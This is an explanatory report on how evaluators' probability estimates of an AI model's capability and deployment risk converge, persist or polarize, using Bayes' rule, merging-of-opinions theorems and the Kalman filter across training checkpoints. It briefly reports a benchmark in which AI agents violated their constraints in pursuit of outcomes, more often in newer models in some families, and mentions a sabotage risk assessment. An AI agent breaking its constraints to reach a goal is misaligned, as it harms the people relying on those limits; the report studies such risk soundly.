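# How evaluators' risk estimates for a changing AI model converge or diverge

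## What are evaluators estimating, and what would count as agreement?

AI developers, outside testing groups and professional forecasters all publish judgements of how dangerous AI models are. Some give a probability, and others give a rating such as "very low". In this report, an evaluator is any person, team or organisation that states a probability or rating for a model's capability or risk and revises it in response to evidence.

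Evaluators often disagree about the same model. In a February 2026 risk report, the developer Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. The testing group METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism is about Anthropic's argument and doesn't show whether METR would have estimated a higher risk.

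Developers keep training their models and releasing new versions. A checkpoint is one saved version, from a training run or a series of releases, that evaluators can test separately. Product names don't reliably identify checkpoints. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes a family name such as "GPT-5", which denotes a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which denotes one fixed version.

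### Two evaluators and one test

Suppose Ana works for a developer and Ben for an outside testing group. Both want to know whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help. The developer saves three successive checkpoints during training, numbered 1 to 3. A checkpoint passes the test if it reaches a target machine inside a simulated network. Before any test, Ana puts the probability that checkpoint 1 has the capability at 20%, and Ben puts it at 5%. These figures are invented, and treating the capability as something a model either has or lacks is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic short.

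### Capability, deployment risk and distant outcomes

Instead of the capability of checkpoint 1, Ana and Ben might be estimating its deployment risk, which is the probability that releasing it leads to serious harm within, say, a year. Or they might be estimating the probability of a distant outcome, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100.

A model's capabilities alone do not determine its deployment risk, because harm also requires an attacker with a motive and a target with weak defences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". The model's own dispositions matter too. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) separates capabilities, the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, the behaviours it may exhibit along the way. Experiments in *Capabilities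 Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capability profiles and found that differences in propensities, such as risk aversion, led to predictable differences in task performance.

How a model is released changes its risk, even when the model stays the same. A company that hosts its own model can refuse requests and monitor use. Once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with enough resources can retrain the model to stop refusing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore holds that a capability safely below the danger threshold in a hosted model can cross that threshold in an open-weight one.

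A small calculation shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. Say Ana and Ben both become 90% sure that checkpoint 1 can break into networks. Ana thinks that a capable model, once released, leads to serious harm with probability 1 in 100. Ben trusts the monitoring and says 1 in 10,000. If an incapable model does no such harm, then

P(harm) = P(capable) × P(harm | capable),

which gives 0.9% for Ana and 0.009% for Ben. They agree completely on the capability and differ a hundredfold on the deployment risk. Nothing in the network test bears on the factor over which they differ.

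In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), real experts estimated how much an AI able to solve given benchmark tasks would raise each factor in a model of ransomware attacks. They showed a similar pattern, with estimates varying much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than for probabilities. Part of this difference may be due to scale, since a probability cannot exceed 1 while a count of attackers has no such limit.

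Distant outcomes depend on models that nobody has built and on how governments and companies respond over decades. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even for a particular route to catastrophe, a dangerous-capability test matters only if the tested ability transfers to the tools, permissions and surroundings that route involves. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. Ana and Ben could agree on every question about checkpoint 1 and still differ that much in their estimates for 2100.

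### How a test result moves an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. The prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after updating on it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls Bayesian methods the natural framework for AI risk because they combine an expert's prior with the results of each new evaluation. It also lists a drawback, that the choice of prior can be subjective. Ana's 20% and Ben's 5% are priors of that kind.

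The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Ana's 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Ben's 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a capable checkpoint passes the network test 80% of the time, and an incapable one passes 10% of the time by luck. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8. A fail has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, about 0.22. If checkpoint 1 passes, Ana's odds go from 1/4 to 2, which is a probability of 67%. Ben's go from 1/19 to 8/19, which is 30%.

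Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and each result adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is +2.08 for a pass and −1.50 for a fail. Ana and Ben interpret the test in the same way, so they add the same number and the difference between their log odds stays the same.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds |
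|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 5% | 15 | 1.56 |
| After a pass | 67% | 30% | 37 | 1.56 |
| After a fail | 5.3% | 1.2% | 4.1 | 1.56 |

The two evaluators can apply the rule perfectly to the same evidence and end up further apart in percentage points than they began. A long run of passes would eventually push both estimates towards 100% and shrink the percentage-point gap to almost nothing.

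That only works if the evidence can distinguish between the hypotheses. Ben might suspect that checkpoint 1 passes because the simulated network resembles exercises published online, and that it would fail in a real company's network. But a model with the general ability and a model that has only learned the familiar exercises could each pass this test 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses would then be 1, so ten thousand more runs would not change Ben's odds between them.

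Statisticians call the missing condition identification, which means that unlimited evidence of the available kind could tell the competing hypotheses apart. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) traces the difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who observed that every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green if examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue". Examining more emeralds before that date does not help decide between the two. In the network case, a different test would help, such as one on a network built from scratch that resembles nothing in the published exercises. Identification therefore depends on both the hypotheses and the tests the evaluators can run.

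### Convergence, lasting gaps and polarization

Given a measure of the distance between two estimates, we can define three possible outcomes of a disagreement. The estimates converge if the distance shrinks towards zero as evidence comes in. There is a lasting gap if the distance settles above zero despite further evidence. The estimates polarize if they move apart on the same evidence; in the simplest case, one rises and the other falls.

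Each definition contains the word "gap" or "away", so whether two estimates count as converging can depend on the scale used to compare them. Suppose Ana puts the deployment risk of checkpoint 1 at 2% and Ben puts it at 1%. After a year of use without incident, Ana puts the risk for the following year at 0.2% and Ben puts it at 0.01%. Their estimates have converged in percentage points, because the difference fell from 1 to 0.19, but they have diverged as a ratio, because Ana's estimate went from 2 times Ben's to 20 times.

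| Pair of estimates | Percentage points | Ratio | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 1 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 0.2% and 0.01% | 0.19 | 20 | 3.00 |
| 25% and 0.1% (the two groups that Lohn cites) | 24.9 | 250 | 5.81 |

The gap between Ana's and Ben's estimates has shrunk to about a fifth of its size in percentage points but more than quadrupled in log odds. Percentage points are the right measure for someone who has to budget for losses. If the harm would cost $1 billion, the gap in expected losses has fallen from $10 million to $1.9 million. Log odds measure how much evidence it would take to move one evaluator to the other's estimate. Ben would once have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 to reach Ana's estimate, and he would now need a ratio of about 20.

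Log odds also show a difference in Ana's and Ben's reasoning that the percentage-point figures hide. Ana's odds fell by a factor of about ten and Ben's by a factor of about a hundred, so they cannot have applied the same likelihood ratio to the quiet year.

The choice of scale can affect whether the gap between two estimates has narrowed or widened only when both estimates move in the same direction. If the new pair lies inside the old one, as when 20% and 5% become 15% and 8%, the gap has narrowed on any scale that preserves order. If the higher estimate rises and the lower one falls, the gap has widened on any such scale.

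Ratings are cruder still. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands of likelihood, for example orders of magnitude, because the data for AI cannot support precise figures. This is sensible, but agreement then depends partly on where the boundaries fall. If a band runs from 0.1% to 1%, estimates of 0.12% and 0.9% get the same rating, while 0.9% and 1.1% get different ones.

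Two evaluators can also give the same estimate based on different amounts of evidence. Lohn breaks a probability into the evidence for an outcome, the evidence against it, and ignorance. An estimate of 25% could come from shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Lohn takes this as a reason to supplement probabilities with other measures. A Bayesian could answer that the difference will show up at the next test, when a thinly supported 25% will change a lot and a well-supported one hardly at all. Two evaluators who both estimate 25% today may therefore disagree after that test.

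### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose checkpoint 1 has the capability, but a configuration error in the simulated network blocks every attempt, so the checkpoint fails. Ana and Ben don't know about the error and update as before, to 5.3% and 1.2%. Their estimates are now closer together in percentage points, but both are further from the truth.

Insurers can check a flood risk model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues note that the AI catastrophes described by risk models have not occurred, so there are no outcomes to check those models against. They propose agreement between models as a partial substitute. When models built on different assumptions give similar estimates, confidence should rise, and when the estimates differ, comparing the models helps identify the assumptions that matter most. They add that two models may disagree widely about expected damage yet rank the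 same safeguards in the same order, which may be all that a decision requires.

The argument holds only to the extent that evaluators reach their estimates independently. Reynolds warns that twenty outputs from one version of a model are not twenty systems, and that comparisons which share test items and related models are not independent replications. Ana and Ben used the same faulty network, so their agreement on a low figure is roughly as much evidence as one of their estimates alone.

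### When the model changes, so does the question

The developer then finishes checkpoint 2. Ana had reached 67% for checkpoint 1 after it passed, but she gives 40% for checkpoint 2 because the developer has removed hacking material from the training data. Her estimate for checkpoint 1 is still 67%. If Ben announces 65% for checkpoint 2 on the same day, a newspaper could compare it with Ana's published 67% and report a consensus, even though the two figures are for different models. Estimates are comparable only if they are for the same target and the same checkpoint.

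In practice that is hard to ensure. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, one named the exact version it had evaluated, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that it was serving the version it had evaluated. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Even Anthropic, the company that named its version, reported some dangerous-capability scores as the maximum over several internal snapshots, including variants with the safeguards removed. The study used only public information, so a company may well have internal records linking the served version to the evaluated one, which would help Ana but not Ben.

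A new checkpoint can also raise or lower the risk itself, a change evaluators call drift. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran older and newer models from nine product families through the same 40 scenarios and counted how often each violated its constraints. The newer model did so less often in five families and more often in four. Nine pairs are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that a successor is not always at least as safe as the model it replaces. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that retained memory, tool policies and workflows can alter behaviour even when the weights stay the same, and recommends testing the full configuration that users will get.

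Some developers try to write risk estimates that apply to more than one checkpoint. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Such a claim is valid only while its assumptions hold. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumptions behind each figure and revisiting the estimate when one fails or when a significantly more capable model appears, rather than only on a fixed schedule.

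In Reynolds's account, an update reopens only the steps of the argument that it affects: claims about what the model outputs need new evidence after a material change, while the task definitions and scoring rules can often stay. Ana and Ben can keep their simulated network once someone has fixed it. Checkpoint 1's results are still some evidence about checkpoint 2, but their weight depends on how much Ana and Ben think training has changed the model, and they may also disagree about that.

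## Why does shared evidence bring evaluators together when the model is fixed?

Suppose the developer stops training at checkpoint 1, so Ana and Ben can test the same unchanging model as often as they like. They both see every result, apply Bayes' rule, and agree on how reliable the test is. Their estimates will usually converge, but the gap between them can temporarily widen, and the mathematical guarantee of convergence is more limited than people often assume.

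### Two hypotheses

Ana and Ben now start further apart than before. Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that checkpoint 1 can break into networks, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. The table shows what their estimates become if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, and if it has a ratio of 100.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Ana | Ben | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
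| No evidence yet | 50% | 10% | 40 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 50 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 7 | 2.20 |

As the evidence gets stronger, the gap between the two estimates in percentage points first widens and then narrows. For these priors, the gap is widest at a likelihood ratio of 3, where the estimates are equally far on either side of 50%. Beyond that point, Ana's estimate has little room left to rise, while Ben's is still rising through the middle of the scale.

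The gap in log odds is the same after the strong evidence as it was after a single test, so Ana's odds are still nine times Ben's. Ben's remaining doubt is about 8% and Ana's is 1%, a difference that could matter to someone deciding whether to pay for a defence against the capability.

Repeated tests supply the strong evidence. Each pass in the network test adds 2.08 to the log odds and each fail subtracts 1.50. If checkpoint 1 is capable, about 80% of a long series of runs will be passes, and the average run adds

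0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50 ≈ 1.36.

Ten runs with eight passes have a combined likelihood ratio of about 830,000, so Ana and Ben end up roughly a thousandth of a percentage point apart, both almost certain that the model has the capability. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) proves the general version for a signal that is right with a fixed probability above one half. Anyone whose initial probability is strictly between 0 and 1 approaches certainty about the truth as signals accumulate, by the law of large numbers.

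The multiplication assumes that the runs are independent once we know whether the model is capable. If one quirk of the simulated network affects all ten runs, they provide much less evidence than ten independent tests.

### Estimating a pass rate

Ana and Ben might ask how often checkpoint 1 passes, since asking whether a model "has" a capability is crude. The pass rate p could be anything between 0 and 1, so each of them now needs a prior over all the possible rates.

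Statisticians often use a beta distribution for this, because it makes the updating very simple. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b−1), and its average is a/(a + b). After k passes in n runs, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the probability that the next run passes is

(a + k)/(a + b + n).

An evaluator with a Beta(a, b) prior behaves as if they had already watched a passes and b fails before testing. For example, Ana might have a Beta(5, 5) prior and Ben a Beta(1, 9) prior. Each prior is worth ten imaginary runs, with five passes for Ana and one for Ben. In this example, 60% of the real runs are passes.

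| Runs | Passes | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0 |
| 20 | 12 | 56.7% | 43.3% | 13.3 |
| 200 | 120 | 59.5% | 57.6% | 1.9 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60.0% | 59.8% | 0.2 |

The gap is 4/(n + 10) whatever the results. This time it also shrinks in log odds, from 2.20 before testing to 0.08 after 200 runs. This is because both evaluators' estimates approach a rate in the middle of the scale, where a small gap in percentage points is also a small gap in log odds.

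The steady narrowing depends on the two priors being equally firm. Suppose Ana has hardly any opinion, with a Beta(1, 1) prior, while Ben's 10% rests on the equivalent of a hundred runs, a Beta(10, 90) prior. Checkpoint 1 then passes nine of its first ten runs. Ana's estimate rises from 50% to 83% and Ben's from 10% to 17%, so the gap grows from 40 points to 66. If 90% of runs keep passing, the gap falls to 39 points after 100 runs, 7 after 1,000 and less than 1 after 10,000. An observer who checked only after ten runs would have concluded that the evidence was making their estimates diverge.

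### Savage's claim and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Statisticians who treat probability as personal opinion can use this kind of convergence to answer the objection that science built on personal opinions cannot be objective. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart quote Leonard Savage and two co-authors, who wrote in 1963 that opinions that differ at first approximately merge as the evidence comes in, and that this is "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". Savage had published a version of the mathematical result in 1954, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general one in 1962.

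Their theorem does not need a fixed pass rate, or any hidden rate at all. It concerns two people who assign probabilities to every event in an infinite sequence of observations. Call Ana's probabilities P and Ben's Q. After n results, let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the future of the sequence:

dₙ = sup over A of |P(A | first n results) − Q(A | first n results)|.

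The event A could be "the next run passes", "at least half of the next hundred runs pass" or "the long-run pass rate is above 70%". Mathematicians call this measure the total variation distance. It runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 1, when one person is sure of some event that the other rules out.

The theorem's one condition is that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. So Ana must not rule out anything that Ben thinks possible. If this condition holds, dₙ shrinks to zero with probability 1 according to Q.

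So Ben is certain that their predictions will merge. For Ana to be equally certain, the condition must also hold with their roles reversed. When it does, neither evaluator gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible, and both expect their predictions to merge. They can still disagree greatly about how probable things are. Priors of 99% and 1% satisfy the condition, but priors of one in a million and zero do not.

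QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the result using a ratio. The ratio is the probability that Ben gave in advance to the exact record of results so far, divided by the probability that Ana gave to it. Each new result multiplies the ratio by the probability Ben gave that result just beforehand, divided by Ana's. Under the theorem's condition, Ben is certain that the ratio will settle at some finite number above zero. Once it has settled, new results no longer favour either person's predictions, which can only happen if the predictions have become nearly the same.

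In the lecture's main example, a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. As the flips accumulate, the ratio of the probability the sceptic gave the whole sequence to the probability the optimist gave it approaches about 1 to 76. The sceptic forecasts the early flips worse, but the ratio levels off because the two evaluators' forecasts of later flips become nearly identical.

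Without the condition, evaluators can fail to converge. Suppose one is certain that the pass rate is 30% and the other is certain that it is 75%. No result changes either estimate, so their predictions for the next run always stay 45 percentage points apart. The total variation distance between their beliefs is 1 from the start, because each is certain of a long-run rate that the other considers impossible.

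The condition covers even infinitely detailed events, such as a long-run rate of exactly 65%. A beta prior spreads its probability smoothly over all possible rates, so it gives zero probability to any single exact rate. If the coin really has a fixed rate of 65%, both observers had given zero probability to the type of sequence they are watching, and the theorem does not apply. QuantEcon instead uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which both posteriors approach the same narrow bell curve.

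### Merged predictions can hide a disagreement

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about predictions of future observations, while evaluators of AI models mostly care about something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a model has a general ability to break into networks.

Ben suspects that checkpoint 1 has merely learned exercises published online, so there are three hypotheses: the model has the general ability, it has only learned the exercises, or it has done neither. It passes 80% of runs under either of the first two hypotheses and 10% under the third. Suppose Ana's priors for the three are 45%, 5% and 50%, and Ben's are 1%, 9% and 90%. Both give every hypothesis a nonzero probability, so the theorem applies.

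Before testing, Ana expects a pass with probability 45% and Ben with probability 17%. After eight passes in ten runs, both have practically dropped the third hypothesis, and their predictions are almost identical, at 80%. But they now disagree more about the general ability. Ana's probability for it has risen from 45% to 90% and Ben's from 1% to 10%, so the gap that matters has grown from 44 to 80 percentage points. Further runs on the same network will not change either probability.

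Showing that evaluators will agree on the hidden quantity requires a different theorem, which Joseph Doob proved in 1949. Liang states it for repeated, independent observations whose probabilities depend on one fixed parameter. If different parameter values imply different probabilities for the observations (identification), the posterior concentrates around the true value, except possibly for a set of values to which the evaluator's own prior gave probability zero. That set can include every value but one. For example, an evaluator who is certain that the parameter is 0 satisfies the theorem but can never learn that it has a different value.

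### How long convergence takes

Neither theorem gives the speed at which evaluators converge. QuantEcon calculates it for the sceptic and the optimist watching the 65% coin. Their probabilities for the next flip start 78 percentage points apart and differ by about 1 point after 600 flips. The total variation distance falls much less, from 0.99 to 0.23, so they still differ by 23 points on some questions, such as whether the long-run rate is above 64%. This distance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips, so halving it takes four times as many flips.

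The lecture also draws coins at random from the sceptic's prior. After 2,000 flips, the distance was below 0.30 in 68% of 80 simulated histories. The five slowest histories all involved coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time. The optimist had given such low rates almost no weight and needed many flips to take them seriously. Similarly, an evaluator who initially expects a dangerous behaviour to be common will take a long time to lower their estimate if the model shows it only once in a thousand runs.

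People who start out nearly certain of something false are slower still. Brody (2022), in *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians*, simulated two Bayesians choosing between five possible answers. One initially gave the second answer a 96% probability, the other gave the third 96%, and each gave the remaining four answers 1% apiece. The fourth answer was true. Both watched the same stream of information, a steady signal of the truth mixed with random noise. Brody tracked the distance between their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1, starting at about 0.86.

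The distance fell on average, but in individual simulations it often rose for long stretches. With a weak signal, it trended upward for some 40 years in about half of the simulations and typically took about 100 years to halve. With a signal eleven times stronger, it halved within two years. Brody reports the 40-year and 100-year figures from simulations that the paper does not show, and the years are just the model's unit of time, so the comparison between the two signals is more informative than the durations. The time needed falls with the square of the signal's strength, so a signal eleven times stronger works 121 times as fast.

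In Brody's set-up with two possible answers and a signal strength of 1, the evidence adds an average of 0.5 per year to the log odds of the true answer. Someone who starts out 99% confident in the false answer puts the log odds of the true one at −4.6, and so needs about nine years of average evidence to reach 50%. Someone who starts out 80% confident needs under three years. Over two years the noise is larger than the signal, so the first person's view will have barely moved, and an onlooker could easily mistake correct updating for stubbornness. Brody argues that psychologists have made this mistake when they treat confirmation bias as proof that people are not Bayesian, though he does not claim that Bayesian reasoning explains all confirmation bias.

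Shared evidence does not always reduce disagreement, even on average. QuantEcon constructs a case with five possible outcomes. One forecaster gives each outcome 20%, and the other gives them 0%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, so the total variation distance between their forecasts is 0.20. A first clue reveals only whether the outcome is among the first two or the last three. Averaging over what the clue might be, the first forecaster expects the distance to rise to 0.30 and the second expects it to rise to 0.23. A later clue that reveals the outcome removes the disagreement.

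### When one evaluator rules out what the other allows

Nielsen and Stewart consider cases where the theorem's condition holds only in part. Suppose Ben thinks every pass rate from 0 to 50% is equally likely for checkpoint 1 and rules out higher rates, while Ana thinks every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Ana's range includes all of Ben's, so Ben is certain that their predictions will merge. Ana isn't certain, because she gives a probability of one half to rates that Ben has ruled out.

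Any such pair of opinions can be split up in this way. Ana's probabilities P are a mixture

P = δ Pₐ + (1 − δ) Pₛ,

where Pₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's probabilities and Pₛ puts all its weight on something to which Ben gives probability zero. The share δ measures how far Ana's opinion is compatible with Ben's, and here it is one half. Nielsen and Stewart's "consensus-or-polarization law" is that Ana must give probability δ to merging, with the total variation distance going to 0, and probability 1 − δ to the distance going to 1. She must give probability zero to everything in between, such as a distance that settles at 0.6 or swings back and forth for ever. With δ = 1 the law reduces to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

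The proof treats Ana's opinion as the toss of a coin with bias δ. If the coin lands on Pₐ, the original theorem applies. If it lands on Pₛ, something will happen that Ben had given probability zero. Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero, so the distance goes to 1.

The law still assumes that the evidence eventually settles every question the evaluators have opinions about, and that Ben can update on any finite record that Ana thinks possible. He can do so here, because even a pass rate below 50% could produce a long run of passes by luck. If the true rate is 70% and 70 of the first 100 runs pass, Ana's estimate of the chance that the next run passes is about 70%, while Ben's is about 49%, just under his 50% limit.

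"Polarization" in this law refers to the total variation distance, so two evaluators can polarize completely on one question while their estimates on another move closer together. Ana and Ben began with estimates of 50% and 25% for the next run. In the long run these go to 70% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 20 and then stays there. But on whether the long-run rate is above one half, Ana's probability goes to 100% while Ben's remains at zero.

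Nielsen and Stewart think the original theorem offers little comfort. They argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity, which assumes a great deal of agreement before any evidence arrives. When there are finitely many possibilities, people can satisfy the condition by giving none of them probability zero. But with a continuous range of pass rates, everyone must give probability zero to almost every exact value. The condition then depends on whether two people give probability zero to the same sets of values, which Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary as well as sufficient for opinions to merge.

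They also point out that the theorem relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Savage's axioms for rational preference require this only for finitely many events, so some people who obey the axioms and hold compatible opinions can disagree forever.

Two evaluators running a few hundred tests can easily choose priors that don't rule out any pass rate, and the beta-binomial figures are a better guide for them than results that assume infinitely many tests. The objection is stronger when the evaluators disagree about what kind of process they are observing.

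### What a changing model breaks

If the developer resumes training, the beta-binomial calculation and Doob's theorem no longer apply, because both require repeated observations of one fixed quantity. Suppose checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 have true pass rates of 30%, 60% and 90%, and each passes exactly that share of 100 runs. If Ana and Ben start again from their priors, Beta(5, 5) and Beta(1, 9), and pool all 300 runs, Ana estimates a pass rate of 59.7% and Ben 58.4%. Their estimates differ by only about a point, but both are some 30 points too low for checkpoint 3, the model that the developer is about to release.

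If the evaluators throw away the old results and return to their original priors at each new checkpoint, the gap goes back to 40 points every time. If Ben's group gets only ten runs before the next checkpoint, the gap never falls below 20 points, however many checkpoints they test.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still applies in principle, since it allows the process behind the observations to change in any way, but its condition becomes hard to meet. Ana and Ben now need compatible opinions about the whole future course of training as well as about one pass rate. If each is certain of a different rate of improvement, a long enough record will show something that at least one of them had ruled out.

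A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which QuantEcon applies to merging, shows how strict the requirement is in a simple case. Suppose each checkpoint gets a score with random noise of standard deviation 1, and Ana and Ben each have a fixed forecast for every checkpoint, so no score changes their view of the next one. If their forecasts for checkpoint m differ by μₘ, their predictions of the whole future merge only if the sum of the squared differences μₘ² is finite. The sum is finite if the difference is 2/m (2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on). It is infinite if the difference stays at 2. It is also infinite if the difference shrinks as 2/√m, even though their forecasts for the next score then converge. When their predictions do merge, the evidence isn't the cause, because their forecasts for distant checkpoints were already close before they saw any scores.

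Both merging theorems also assume that the evaluators see the same record. But a developer tests internal checkpoints that outsiders never see, so the theorems don't apply to Ana and Ben. Their situation is closer to the one in Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, where people share a prior but have different private information.

Pooling every result and discarding every old result rest on extreme assumptions about how much training changes a model. To do better, Ana and Ben need to decide how much weight to give results from checkpoint 1 when they test checkpoint 2.

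## How should an estimate be updated when the model changes between checkpoints?

When Ana and Ben pooled 300 runs from three checkpoints, their estimate for checkpoint 3 was about 30 percentage points too low, because two thirds of the runs came from weaker models. Averaging more results reduces random error, but it also brings in older results. If training keeps changing the model, the error they add eventually outweighs the benefit of averaging.

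### What goes wrong with pooling

A very simple model of drift shows when this happens. Suppose checkpoint m has a capability level xₘ, in points on some test scale. Training moves the level by a random step, and the test adds noise to it:

xₘ = xₘ₋₁ + step, where the step has mean 0 and variance q,

yₘ = xₘ + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance r.

Statisticians call the first line a random walk. A step is as likely to go down as up, and knowing one step doesn't help predict the next. This example uses q = 1 and r = 4, so training typically moves the level by about 1 point, and a test score typically differs from the level by about 2 points.

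Ana averages the scores of the latest n checkpoints and uses the result as her estimate for the newest one. Test noise contributes r/n to the variance of her error, and the changes in the model since the older tests contribute q(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n).

| Checkpoints averaged | Ana's typical error | The error she expects if she thinks the model is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
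| 12 | 1.96 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 2.52 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 5.73 | 0.20 |

Averaging the scores from four checkpoints works well, but with more than twelve, Ana would do better to use only the newest score. Her confidence is a bigger problem than her error, because after 100 checkpoints she would report a margin of 0.2 points when her typical error would be almost 30 times that.

### Revising a belief and updating it

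Ana mistakenly treats all the scores as information about one unchanging model. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) distinguishes two ways of changing a stored set of beliefs. Revision incorporates new information about a static world, while update brings the beliefs in line with a world that has changed. One of the paper's examples of an update is the database instruction "increase Joe's salary by 5%". The old salary was correct when it was entered but is now out of date.

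An evaluator can draw different conclusions from the same sentence, depending on whether it reports a discovery about the old checkpoint or a change made in the new one. Suppose Ana knows that checkpoint 1 has exactly one of two skills, finding software flaws or writing code that exploits them, but she doesn't know which. She then hears that the model can find flaws. If someone has discovered this about checkpoint 1, she can conclude that checkpoint 1 cannot write exploits. But if the developer has trained the skill into checkpoint 2, she can't conclude anything about exploits, because checkpoint 1 may have been able to write them and checkpoint 2 may have kept that ability. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that the standard logical rules for revision need drastic changes before they can describe updates.

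Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, find the contrast between static and dynamic worlds somewhat misleading. They think revision requires only that propositions keep their truth values, even if the world changes. "The model can break into networks" may be false in March and true in May, but the truth value of "checkpoint 2 can break into networks" doesn't change. The survey chapter *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) makes the same point about time-stamped statements. An earlier related paper, *A Knowledge Based Framework for Belief Change Part II* (1994), says that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

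So Ana can keep Bayes' rule. She has to label each result with its checkpoint and decide how she thinks the checkpoints are related.

An evaluator often won't know whether a surprising result reflects a change in the model or a mistake in her earlier belief. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a bird that turns out to have a broken wing. The wing may have just broken, or the observer may have been wrong from the start to think it was intact. In general, the new evidence alone cannot settle which.

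Bayes' rule can still divide the probability between the explanations. Ana starts at 20% for checkpoint 1 and uses the network test from before, where a pass has a likelihood ratio of 8 and a fail about 0.22. She thinks there is a 10% chance that training adds the capability between checkpoints, and that the model keeps it afterwards. Checkpoint 1 fails and checkpoint 2 passes. Her probabilities are now:

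- 42% that neither checkpoint has the capability and the pass was luck
- 37% that training added the capability
- 21% that checkpoint 1 had it all along and the test missed it

Ana's estimate for checkpoint 1 fell to 5% after the fail, and a test on a different model brought it back up to 21%. Unlike the bird's observer, she can test checkpoint 1 again if the developer kept it, and a pass would raise her estimate to 68%.

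The order of the results matters too. After a fail at checkpoint 1 and a pass at checkpoint 2, Ana gives checkpoint 2 a 58% chance of having the capability. If the results had come in the opposite order, she would give it 34%. With one unchanging model, she would give 31% in either order. Klumpp (2005), in *Linear Learning in Changing Environments*, proves a version of this for a hidden state that can switch at any time. Correct Bayesian updating then gives recent signals more weight than old ones, because the learner has to "unlearn" old information at some rate.

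### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter does this unlearning at the right rate for the random-walk model. Rudolf Kalman published it in 1960 as a way to track a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Ana's belief about the current checkpoint is a bell curve whose mean is her estimate and whose variance is P. When a new checkpoint arrives, she takes three steps.

1. **Predict.** Her estimate stays the same, because a step is as likely to go down as up. Her variance grows to M = P + q.
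2. **Compare.** She tests the checkpoint and subtracts her estimate from the score y.
3. **Correct.** She moves her estimate by a share K of that difference, where K = M/(M + r). Her variance falls to (1 − K)M.

The share K is called the gain. It is close to 1 when Ana's existing estimate is much less certain than the test result, and close to 0 when her estimate is much more certain.

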